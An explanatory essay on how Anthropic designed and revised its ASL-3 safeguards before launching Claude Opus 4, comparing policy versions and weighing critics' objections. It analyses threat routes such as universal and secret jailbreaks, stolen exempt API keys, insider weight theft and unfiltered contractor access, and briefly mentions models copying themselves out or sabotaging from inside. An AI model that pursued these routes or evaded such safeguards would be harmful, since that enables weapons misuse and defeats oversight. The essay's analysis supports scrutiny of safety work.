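# How Anthropic built its ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards before Claude Opus 4

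## What ASL-3 is and what Anthropic had to build

On 22 May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to run under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic wrote ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests, and according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed the protections, but it activated them as a precaution and kept evaluating. If it found that the model did not need them, it might return to its earlier, weaker protections.

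Anthropic based this decision on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had published 20 months earlier, on 19 September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary policy that ties the protections a model needs to the dangerous things the model can do. Perrigo called the launch of Claude Opus 4 the policy's "first real test" in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

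### The logic of the policy

Anthropic's chief executive explained the policy's reasoning at a summit of governments in Britain a few weeks after the policy appeared. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) argued that the general improvement of AI is predictable but the arrival of any particular skill is not, and that some of the skills are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of sprouting a rocket booster. In response, Anthropic committed to naming dangerous capabilities in advance and testing for them at regular intervals. If a model shows one of these capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy that model, or train more powerful ones, until certain safeguards are in place.

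The policy later called the "if" a Capability Threshold and the "then" a set of Required Safeguards. The safeguards come in numbered levels, which Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and requires no special measures. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was the next level. The number belongs to the protections rather than the model, though Anthropic itself speaks loosely of "an ASL-3 model". The comparison with biosafety fails at the highest levels, because the pathogens that require the strictest laboratories already exist, while in 2023 nobody had built the systems that the highest ASLs would cover. Anthropic acknowledged this and put off defining ASL-4 until its models reached ASL-3.

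In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. It meant that a late safeguard could delay a launch. Amodei told the summit that staff should expect a missed RSP deadline to affect the company's ability to train models and ship on time. He added that several teams, including security, had needed to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, which turned out to be about right.

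This promise depends on Anthropic, which runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. The company lists three revisions of the policy before Claude Opus 4's release and a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force at launch, having taken effect eight days earlier. It requires Anthropic to show that a model falls sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, then even without proof that the model is dangerous, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. A model can therefore run under ASL-3 while nobody knows whether it needs to, and Anthropic foresaw in a footnote that this might last for "a substantial period".

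Version 2.2 also covers what happens if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, may then approve stopgaps that give the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers or keep the weights on an isolated network. If no stopgap is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete it.

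### The threshold that triggers ASL-3

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 is CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it could significantly help people with only basic scientific or technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

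"Significantly" is hard to interpret in that definition, which gives no figure for it. From the start, Anthropic measured the added risk against a baseline of what people could already do in 2023 with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately excluded other companies' language models from the comparison. Otherwise, each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and the standard would weaken as the industry advanced.

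### Why there are two standards

An attacker can get help from a model either by using the product that Anthropic sells or by stealing the model and running it privately. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard addresses the first route, and the ASL-3 Security Standard addresses the second.

A thief would want the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the separate filtering and monitoring systems that surround Claude. Anthropic describes this as persistent and unfettered access, the kind it thinks a weapons project would require. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests does travel with the weights, but in version 1.0 Anthropic judged that further training could almost certainly remove it for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

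Neither standard can therefore replace the other, because filters on the public product don't restrict a stolen copy of the model, and protecting the model from theft doesn't stop the public product from answering dangerous questions. The CBRN-3 threshold requires both standards. Another threshold in version 2.2, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, requires only the Security Standard.

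On the deployment side, Anthropic had to defend against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one question is of limited use to someone with a long project. A universal jailbreak is more useful because it works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses more narrowly on "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which also keep the answers detailed and accurate. This matters because some jailbreaks make the model noticeably worse at the task, and a bad answer about a difficult laboratory procedure may be no help.

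To judge how much worse the answers are, testers compare them with those of a helpful-only model, a version without safety training or other safeguards that answers any request as well as it can. Testers also use models without safety mechanisms in the tests for CBRN-3 itself, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Anthropic requires them to assume that an attacker might get round the refusal or steal the weights.

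### The baseline

All of Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2 measures, and ASL-3 adds to those measures without replacing them.

The deployment half of ASL-2 starts with a usage policy that forbids at least the most harmful uses, and with model cards, which describe each new model's capabilities and limitations. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, and it automatically detects harmful prompts and answers. By September 2023, Claude.ai, Anthropic's API and its distribution partners were using a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to do this. Where customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), Anthropic filters the data and checks that the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. Users can report dangerous outputs, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks.

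The security half of ASL-3 aims for a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", meaning those who take a chance when one appears and do not plan a long campaign. The measures are what one would expect of a careful technology company: supplier reviews, visitor logs, physical security keys for sensitive work, regular staff training, segmented networks and outside audits. One measure is specific to AI, a set of strict rules on how many copies of the model weights exist and where they may be stored.

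This baseline was clearly weak on the deployment side. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that when it made the ASL-3 commitment, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". That was true of AI models in general. Refusal training stopped people who asked directly but did little to stop people who had looked up a jailbreak.

Under ASL-3, the deployed model must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The weights must be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. To meet the first requirement, Anthropic had to build classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers miss, a process for finding and patching jailbreaks, and a way to exempt scientists with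 a legitimate need. To meet the second, it added more than 100 security controls.

Anthropic describes many of its main security controls as best practice already established by other security-conscious organisations. It describes one control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as more experimental. There were no comparable established practices for stopping universal jailbreaks. Amodei had told the summit in 2023 that keeping a capable model from giving out dangerous information under expert attack would "require research breakthroughs".

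### The evidence, and who wrote it

Most of the public detail on the finished safeguards is in two reports that Anthropic published in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (the Activation report) covers both standards and matches each written requirement to the measures meant to satisfy it. It explains a few security controls at some length but summarises the rest at a high level, partly because security professionals would recognise them.

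The evidence for the deployment half is in the Deployment Safeguards Report, which contains the results of attack tests, an experiment with novices, and an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic wrote it because the RSP requires the company to document how it has met each standard before its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a release. Anthropic published a redacted version, removing proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and analyses it still regarded as preliminary. It also did not publish the details of its threat models or its documentation of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms.

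Some of this secrecy is hard to object to, since a published list of the most worrying routes to a weapon would help someone trying to build one. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's case that it has mapped the threats well enough, and making that case compellingly is the first requirement of the Deployment Standard.

Both reports are also Anthropic's accounts of its own work. The company wrote the standard, built the safeguards, decided what the standard meant and then concluded that it had met it. Anthropic interpreted "robust" as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledged that others might demand wider coverage or more assurance, and gave its reasons for not doing so. A reader who prefers a stricter interpretation could accept every result in the report and still disagree that Anthropic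 met the standard.

The admissions in the two reports are probably better evidence than the verdict, especially the specific ones. For example, Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing data "preliminary", admitting to its customers and critics that this control was not finished. The reports also include several general disclaimers, such as a statement that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect", but these are weaker evidence because a company risks little by making them.

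Which parts of ASL-3 took longest to build, and what was still unfinished when Claude Opus 4 was released? Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic could not release a model that needs ASL-3 until the slowest part was ready, so build times matter to any developer that makes a similar commitment. The unfinished work affects how far the safeguards could have been relied on if they had turned out to be necessary. Anthropic activated them early partly to leave room for debugging, and it would have had less room with a model known to be past the threshold.

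Neither report contains a schedule of the work, so the dates have to come from other documents. One of the most useful is a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published in October 2024, about seven months before the launch. By then, many of the planned security measures were in place, but the deployment safeguards were still under development.

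## How the written requirements changed between 2023 and 2025

Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 standard during the 20 months it spent preparing to meet it. Version 1.0 of the RSP, from September 2023, was mostly a list of measures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the list with criteria that Anthropic has to argue it has met. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the set of employees from whom Anthropic promised to protect its model weights. Whether Anthropic met ASL-3 therefore depends partly on which version one uses.

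### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to have "containment" measures, mostly security, in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

The main deployment test was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. To pass, the model had to withstand attempts by world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, to get help useful for causing a catastrophe while all its safeguards were running. The testing had to cover at least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. Anthropic expected it to take at least many dozens of hours per topic and wanted specialists in these particular threats rather than students or people with general expertise in the field. If customers could fine-tune the model, the testers also had to try attacking it through fine-tuning.

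Several other measures were just as concrete. Classifiers or similar tools would detect attempts at misuse, and Anthropic or its customers would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Anthropic would apply the same rules to its internal use, where it would also monitor for AI systems unexpectedly trying to act in the real world. Vetted researchers could access a dangerous capability in limited cases, for example if cancer research depended on it. Anthropic would disclose vulnerabilities and incidents to other AI companies. It would also promptly patch any jailbreak it learned of that enabled catastrophic harm, for example within half the time the harm would realistically take to occur.

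The security goal was to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and to prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". The goal already excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. An appendix described how Anthropic would reach it. Employees would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, the insider-threat programme would require more than one person for sensitive steps, and a dedicated security team would help test for insider threats. The appendix excluded no category of insider. Anthropic based the appendix on a forthcoming report from the research organisation RAND, and promised to publish a fuller list of its own measures after that report came out.

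This was less precise than it looks. The dozens of hours were an expectation, the halved patching time was an example, and Anthropic never put a figure on "significant expense". But some of the items, such as whether Anthropic kept its logs for 30 days, had a yes-or-no answer.

### From a list of measures to an argued case

Anthropic described the ASL-3 requirements in version 2.0 as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The Deployment Standard now asks whether the safeguards make the system robust to persistent attempts at misuse, a phrase that Anthropic later had to interpret for itself. To show that they do, Anthropic has to meet seven criteria:

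- make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could catastrophically misuse the model
- build a series of defensive layers, each designed to catch what earlier layers miss
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently
- show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe
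- decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted risk, and review its performance regularly
- set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls make up the difference
- document how models on other companies' platforms will meet the same criteria

The Security Standard has four criteria: a threat model, controls in line with established security frameworks, plans for audits, and the same documentation for other companies' platforms. The controls make up most of the standard and cover access to the weights, the software supply chain, monitoring and staffing. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or related work.

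Version 2.0 also names the attackers Anthropic must protect the weights from: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and the roughly ten non-state groups with exceptional resources, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm these actors can already do. That is plausible for a state that employs its own weapons scientists, but version 2.0 still drops version 1.0's promise to make theft expensive for states.

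*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online commentary on version 2.0, points out that "containment" was supposed to cover both a model copying itself out of the company and a thief taking it, but version 2.0 covers only security. This is a smaller loss, and it matters little for ASL-3 because Anthropic had already judged in version 1.0 that models at that level were unlikely to escape.

The new procedure resembles a safety case, a structured argument that operators in other high-risk industries make before running a plant. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept the written case that Anthropic has met the standard, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The safeguards must be re-approved at least once a year.

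A good argument for this approach is that nobody in 2023 knew how to stop universal jailbreaks, so any fixed list of measures was partly a guess. A company could also complete such a list and remain unsafe, since keeping logs for 30 days does not by itself stop an attack. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to consider whether the whole system works. It also adds requirements that version 1.0 lacked, such as saying in advance what evidence would show that the deployed safeguards are working.

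The drawback is that the standard became much harder to fail. A footnote in version 2.0 says that the red-teaming criterion sets no number of hours, no level of access for the testers and no pass mark. Anthropic's reason is that the right pass mark depends on how well it monitors the system and how fast it patches jailbreaks. This makes sense, because a filter that occasionally lets harmful content through is tolerable if someone notices and fixes it within hours. But it also means that a bad red-teaming result doesn't have to count as a failure if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer believe that the other safeguards make up for it.

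The wording of the red-teaming test also softened. The 2023 test required the experts to fail. Under the wording used from 2024, realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to succeed "consistently", and help counts only if it "greatly increases" their ability to cause harm "relative to other available tools". The last phrase may matter because the red-teaming criterion lacks the exclusion of other companies' language models that Anthropic applied when it defined the dangerous capability. As written, the criterion could allow Anthropic to point to a rival's unsafe model as one of the available tools.

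Anthropic justified the extra flexibility partly by its experience in the first year. It admitted on its page of policy updates to four cases in which it had not followed the letter of version 1.0, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. All four concerned the testing of models, not the ASL-3 safeguards, which no model had yet needed. This experience is therefore weak support for loosening those safeguards.

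Many of the specific measures Anthropic had promised in 2023 survived in the safeguard plans it published on the day version 2.0 took effect. These included approval by more than one person for access to weights, decoy weights to catch intruders, and restricted access to training techniques. But Anthropic labelled the descriptions "non-binding", so it still intended to take these measures, though it was no longer committed to them.

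### Version 2.1 and the missing ASL-4

In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic left the ASL-3 criteria unchanged. It added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected this threshold to need security strong enough to stop states. Version 2.1 requires only ASL-3 security for the lower of the two new thresholds, the entry-level-researcher threshold.

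The same update withdrew a 2023 promise to define the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic now committed only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Claude Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of releasing a risky model without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. The accusation is about half right. By the launch, Anthropic had described dangerous capabilities beyond CBRN-3, which was much of what it had promised. But it had not described the ASL-4 safeguards, and in version 2.2 it said only that it planned to add them later. "Quietly" is also a bit harsh, since Anthropic stated the decision in the changelog and explained that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

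### Comparing 2023 with the launch

The table compares version 1.0 with version 2.2. "Dropped" means the requirement is absent from the later policy, though Anthropic may still have met it in practice.

| Item | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming result | World-class experts fail to get catastrophically useful help | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently | Loosened |
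| Red-teaming effort | At least many dozens of hours per topic expected | No number | Dropped |
| Domains tested | At least CBRN and cybersecurity | The capability that triggers the standard, so CBRN | Loosened |
| Automated detection | Classifiers or similar tools | A series of defensive layers, with automated detection still part of ASL-2 | Kept |
| Logs | At least 30 days | "Any necessary retention" | Loosened |
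| Use inside Anthropic | Automated detection and 30-day logs for all use | Access controls and monitoring, with no set period for logs | Loosened |
| Vetted users | Access in limited cases, with oversight | Access under set criteria, with controls that give equivalent assurance | Kept |
| Finding jailbreaks | A channel for outsiders to report them | Anthropic must show that it will identify them promptly | Tightened |
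| Fixing jailbreaks | Promptly, for example in half the time the harm would take | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger | Loosened |
| Disclosing flaws to other AI companies | Required | Absent | Dropped |
| Threat model and regular review of the deployed system | Absent from the deployment measures | Required | Tightened |
| Other companies' platforms | Contracts bind partners to the same or similar measures | Anthropic documents how models there meet the standard | Kept |
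| Theft by non-state attackers | Unlikely to succeed, with about ten groups excluded | "Highly protected" against most, with about ten groups excluded | Kept |
| Theft by states | Impossible without significant expense | Only broad, untargeted attacks are in scope | Loosened |
| Theft by insiders | Multi-party controls and insider-threat testing, with no exclusions | Only insiders without access to systems that process weights are in scope | Loosened |
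| Staff access to weights | Indirect, through managed interfaces | Minimised and monitored | Loosened |
| Training techniques | Need-to-know access | Absent from the ASL-3 criteria | Dropped |
| Security staffing | "Substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees | Tightened |
| Checks on security | External reviews and an in-house red team | Plans for audits, independent validation of the threat model, and independent attack tests | Tightened |
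| ASL-4 | Define its capabilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Dropped |

Anthropic loosened or dropped 12 of these 20 items, tightened four and kept four. The count shouldn't carry much weight, because some items matter much more than others and a few of the labels are debatable. The duty to find jailbreaks, for example, probably matters more than a fixed period for keeping logs. Anthropic also moved cybersecurity to a list of capabilities that it would keep assessing without committing to particular safeguards.

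Nearly all of these changes came with version 2.0, while Anthropic was still building the deployment safeguards. The seven deployment criteria then stayed the same until Claude Opus 4, but the Security Standard changed during that time.

### The insider exclusion

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an employee fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state.

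Anthropic rewrote the footnote in version 2.2 to promise robust controls against "basic" insider risk and to put both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't depend on skill. A junior engineer who works on such a system every day counts as a sophisticated insider, while a brilliant hacker in the finance department counts as a basic one. The main text of version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" as in scope, so anyone who skips the footnote will misunderstand the scope.

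Anthropic gave a reason for each of the thresholds that require the Security Standard. At CBRN-3, it said, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and relatively few employees could steal the weights. At the lower threshold for automated AI research, the main danger is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require theft. The company called the change "a minor revision" on its updates page.

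The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He doubted that the revision was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. He thought the phrase could cover a large share of the technical staff if it includes everyone who can operate on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders, because criminals commonly break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

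In its argument about CBRN-3, Anthropic is right that a jailbreak anyone can copy is the easier route to mass misuse. But the number of employees who could steal the weights is the wrong thing to count, because one is enough if the stolen copy ends up online. Large numbers of people would then have an unguarded model, which is the danger Anthropic describes. Greenblatt similarly argued that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and that it could spread from there. The likelihood of this is hard to judge, and Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to prevent it.

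The argument about AI research is weaker. If the danger at that threshold generally does not depend on theft, it is odd for the policy to require a standard for preventing theft. Version 2.2 also requires Anthropic to argue that it has dealt with the risk of sabotage, which fits the danger better. Greenblatt thought that a model at this level could seriously speed up AI research for whoever stole it and should have stronger security than ASL-3. This objection concerns later models more than Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the risk from CBRN weapons.

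His point about hacked employees exposes a gap in the text. Organised criminals remain in scope, so Anthropic presumably still has to stop a gang that takes over an engineer's laptop. But if the gang bribes the same engineer, the thief is a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. The footnote also doesn't specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. It defines insiders by their access, which staff at the cloud companies that host Claude may also have. In a later online discussion, an Anthropic employee defended the wide reading, which includes such staff, arguing that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work. The employee also offered to push for clearer wording. The narrow reading, which covers only Anthropic's own employees, fits the document better. The list of attackers uses the phrase "internal employees", names corporate espionage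 teams separately, and has a separate criterion for other companies' platforms.

Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had broken its own policy before changing it. The company would have been out of compliance if, before 14 May, it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and its controls met only the weaker version of the standard. Greenblatt did not claim to know this, and he offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security assessment might have found a problem that the company then contained. The timing is suspicious, and the changelog gives reasons for the change but not for making it that week. That isn't enough to establish a breach. Greenblatt also thought that somewhat weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was not a big deal in itself, and worried more that outsiders had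 no way to check.

### Building and redefining

Anthropic met the Deployment Standard mainly by building new defences. The 2024 rewrite made the standard easier to satisfy on paper, but it still required defences against jailbreaks that did not exist in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the 2026 rewrite, credits the standard with pushing the company to develop increasingly sophisticated and accurate methods. Anthropic is praising its own policy here, but the existence of the classifiers supports the claim. The 2024 rewrite also changed the test the classifiers had to pass. Its terms "highly unlikely" and "consistently" leave room for an expert who sometimes succeeds, which version 1.0 did not obviously do.

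The security record is more mixed. Anthropic built a great deal, and its 2025 goal for criminals, terrorists and corporate spies was about as demanding as its 2023 goal. But in 2024 it removed the requirement to protect against states that target the company, and in May 2025 it removed the requirement to protect against employees with access to the systems that process weights. Some of its planned controls, such as approval by more than one person, would make theft harder for those employees too, but Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 without committing that these controls would be enough.

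## Why the deployment safeguards target universal jailbreaks

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, but it doesn't specify which attempts matter most or how often they may succeed. Before designing its safeguards, Anthropic decided to focus on highly effective universal jailbreaks, because it expects that an untrained person would need a model's help for weeks or months to make a weapon. The same assumption affects how fast Anthropic has to patch a jailbreak, since one that works for two days is much less useful to someone who needs three months of help.

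### From long projects to universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's argument starts with how people make weapons. The company consulted the professional services firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a wider group of experts at a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded. In the Activation report, Anthropic judged from these consultations that making weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes at least one bottleneck step. In the Deployment Safeguards Report, it expected the whole process to take weeks to months.

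A non-expert would therefore need a lot of guidance, which Anthropic estimated at dozens of queries over that time. This seems reasonable, since a novice who can't work out alone why an experiment failed will presumably keep going back to the model.

Claude refuses such questions, so the novice also needs a jailbreak, and only a highly effective universal one would keep giving usable answers for the whole project. Anthropic treats universality and accuracy as matters of degree, with more of either making a jailbreak more useful to an attacker.

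According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the launch, the deployment measures target help with extended, end-to-end weapons work, beyond what people could already do without language models. They do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to keep Claude from giving out single facts that are commonly available, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. Anyone can look up that formula, so blocking it would inconvenience chemistry students and hardly hinder an attacker. By Anthropic's standard, then, a screenshot of Claude answering one alarming question is not evidence that ASL-3 has failed.

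### How Anthropic read "robust"

Anthropic took "robust" to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, counting only harm beyond the 2023 baseline. It declined to set a numerical threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability that an attacker succeeds, because nobody has yet established empirically that AI can help individuals build and use these weapons. There are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk, and Anthropic did not think it could confidently estimate the expected damage.

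This argument is persuasive about the probability of a catastrophe, but less so about the safeguards. Anthropic could have set a target for something it can measure, such as the hours of expert effort a universal jailbreak should require. It published a forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, but did not make this a condition of meeting the standard.

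Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter readings of the RSP. The first would require it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that may be far harder to block. The second would require safeguards that are 100% effective against the threats it has identified. Anthropic pointed out that the RSP nowhere demands this much, and that its requirements for monitoring and rapid repair make sense only if some attacks are expected to get through. The policy also describes its approach as "proportional" and "iterative". Anthropic argued that extreme measures would not be worthwhile and could detract from its other work on reducing risk.

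Readings of "robust" that require perfect protection are easy to reject because few critics would insist on them. Anthropic's reading requires only "significant obstacles", which can fall well short of perfection. A lock that takes a burglar two days to pick is a significant obstacle, but the burglar still gets in. The policy's red-teaming criterion is more demanding because it requires that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic must also meet that criterion, so its general reading of "robust" is weaker than one of the policy's specific requirements.

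Anthropic also cited history, saying it had committed to ending the easy availability of universal jailbreaks. Their easy availability was certainly the largest weakness in 2023, but the expert red-teaming test in version 1.0 of the RSP required much more than keeping working jailbreaks away from the general public.

### Seven ways to get sustained help

Anthropic describes seven "threat variants", or ways an attacker might get the help they need. In the one it considers most likely, the attacker searches the internet and finds a universal, highly effective jailbreak. This would be relatively easy without further safeguards, because such jailbreaks exist for most AI models that lack classifiers like Anthropic's.

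Anthropic expects public jailbreaks of this quality to be rare for models behind its classifiers. They are hard to find, and Anthropic thinks few people have much reason to look, because the classifiers block a narrow range of uses and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. The company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has vendors watch for them online, so it should hear about new ones, and it thinks it can usually fix them quickly. Fixing one kind of jailbreak can also stop quite different ones. The weakest of these reasons is the claim that few people have much reason to look, because some people break AI models for fun or reputation, and well-publicised safeguards make an attractive target.

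An attacker might instead find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it significantly before the bounty hunters and the people who post jailbreaks online. Once Anthropic learned of the jailbreak, it could respond. This argument holds only if different people tend to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic gave some support for that in its February 2026 Risk Report, a type of document that has since replaced the Deployment Safeguards Report. It wrote that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, but it now called the chance of an attacker keeping a universal jailbreak secret "plausible". The CBRN-3 threshold is another reason to take that possibility seriously. It concerns people with basic scientific or technical training, which includes many programmers, and someone can be a novice in biology but very good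 at jailbreaking AI models.

An attacker would need more luck to buy a secret jailbreak. Someone has to discover it early and sell it only to people who won't report it to Anthropic, even for the reward. The attacker has to be one of those few buyers, and the purchase itself adds a risk of detection. Anthropic considered this combination unlikely, which seems right.

Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers, so an attacker might pose as a trustworthy customer or steal an exempt customer's API key, the code that lets software use the model. In 2025 Anthropic called this unlikely because it vets these customers, monitors their usage, watches for leaked keys and imposes security requirements. By February 2026 it called this "unlikely, though not implausible" and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

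None of the seven variants covers Anthropic's own contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback until April 2026, eleven months after the launch. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them lacked adequate screening. An attacker among these contractors would not have needed a jailbreak, an exemption or theft. This doesn't mean that anyone misused the access, but a more complete list would have included them.

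In two variants, the attacker either steals the model weights or uses a version without safeguards that another thief has released. Anthropic thought theft would be very difficult for the vast majority of attackers. It added that a thief who released the model would have to do so without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This last point is weak, because Anthropic can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The insiders whom the Security Standard excludes from its scope are also among the people best placed to steal the weights.

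The final variant is a catch-all, in which the attacker gets significant help "despite not doing any of the above". Anthropic's example is someone who asks about seemingly harmless topics and uses the answers for a weapon. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts.

That reason applies to the example but not to the whole category. An attacker could also jailbreak one question at a time, which the safeguards explicitly don't aim to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that each question took ten hours. Thirty questions would then take 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. That is a lot of time, but it might not deter someone who already expects to spend months on the project. But so many attempts would give Anthropic more chances to notice, and a novice would struggle to tell which answers were correct.

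### Whether a short session could be enough

The most important premise is that novices need help over a long period. Anthropic admitted that this might be wrong, because a novice could use the model briefly to make a good plan, then carry it out over weeks or months without the model. The company had no confident view of how likely this is, but it "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months available is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a short interaction.

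This reason shows only that long guidance helps an attacker more than short guidance, not that short guidance is too little. An attacker who can get only one day of help will use that day. If one day is enough, a public jailbreak that works one day in ten is a serious problem, because the attacker can wait for it, and rapid patching would do much less good. Anthropic's fallback is that the classifiers also try to block brief requests, and that most jailbreaks appear to degrade the model's answers. It acknowledged that it is harder to be confident about the reduction in risk in this case.

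Anthropic's experiments on novices are closer to the short session than to the long project. Its *Frontier Red Team* argues for evaluations that "closely mirror our actual threat scenarios", then describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. In a later version, described in the Deployment Safeguards Report, participants could spend up to 16 hours over two or three days. Those with an unguarded model produced significantly better plans than those with only the internet. This suggests that a model can help a novice substantially within 16 hours of work, at least with planning.

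But the plans were still flawed. The Risk Report says that participants who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for the control group, and Anthropic noted that all of them "hit critical failures". A novice who tried to carry out such a plan would presumably have run into a serious problem and needed more help. This is probably the best evidence for Anthropic's premise, although it applies to a model from May 2025. A stronger model might produce a plan without critical failures, which would make a short session much more dangerous. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February 2026 report, and it still had no confident view on short sessions.

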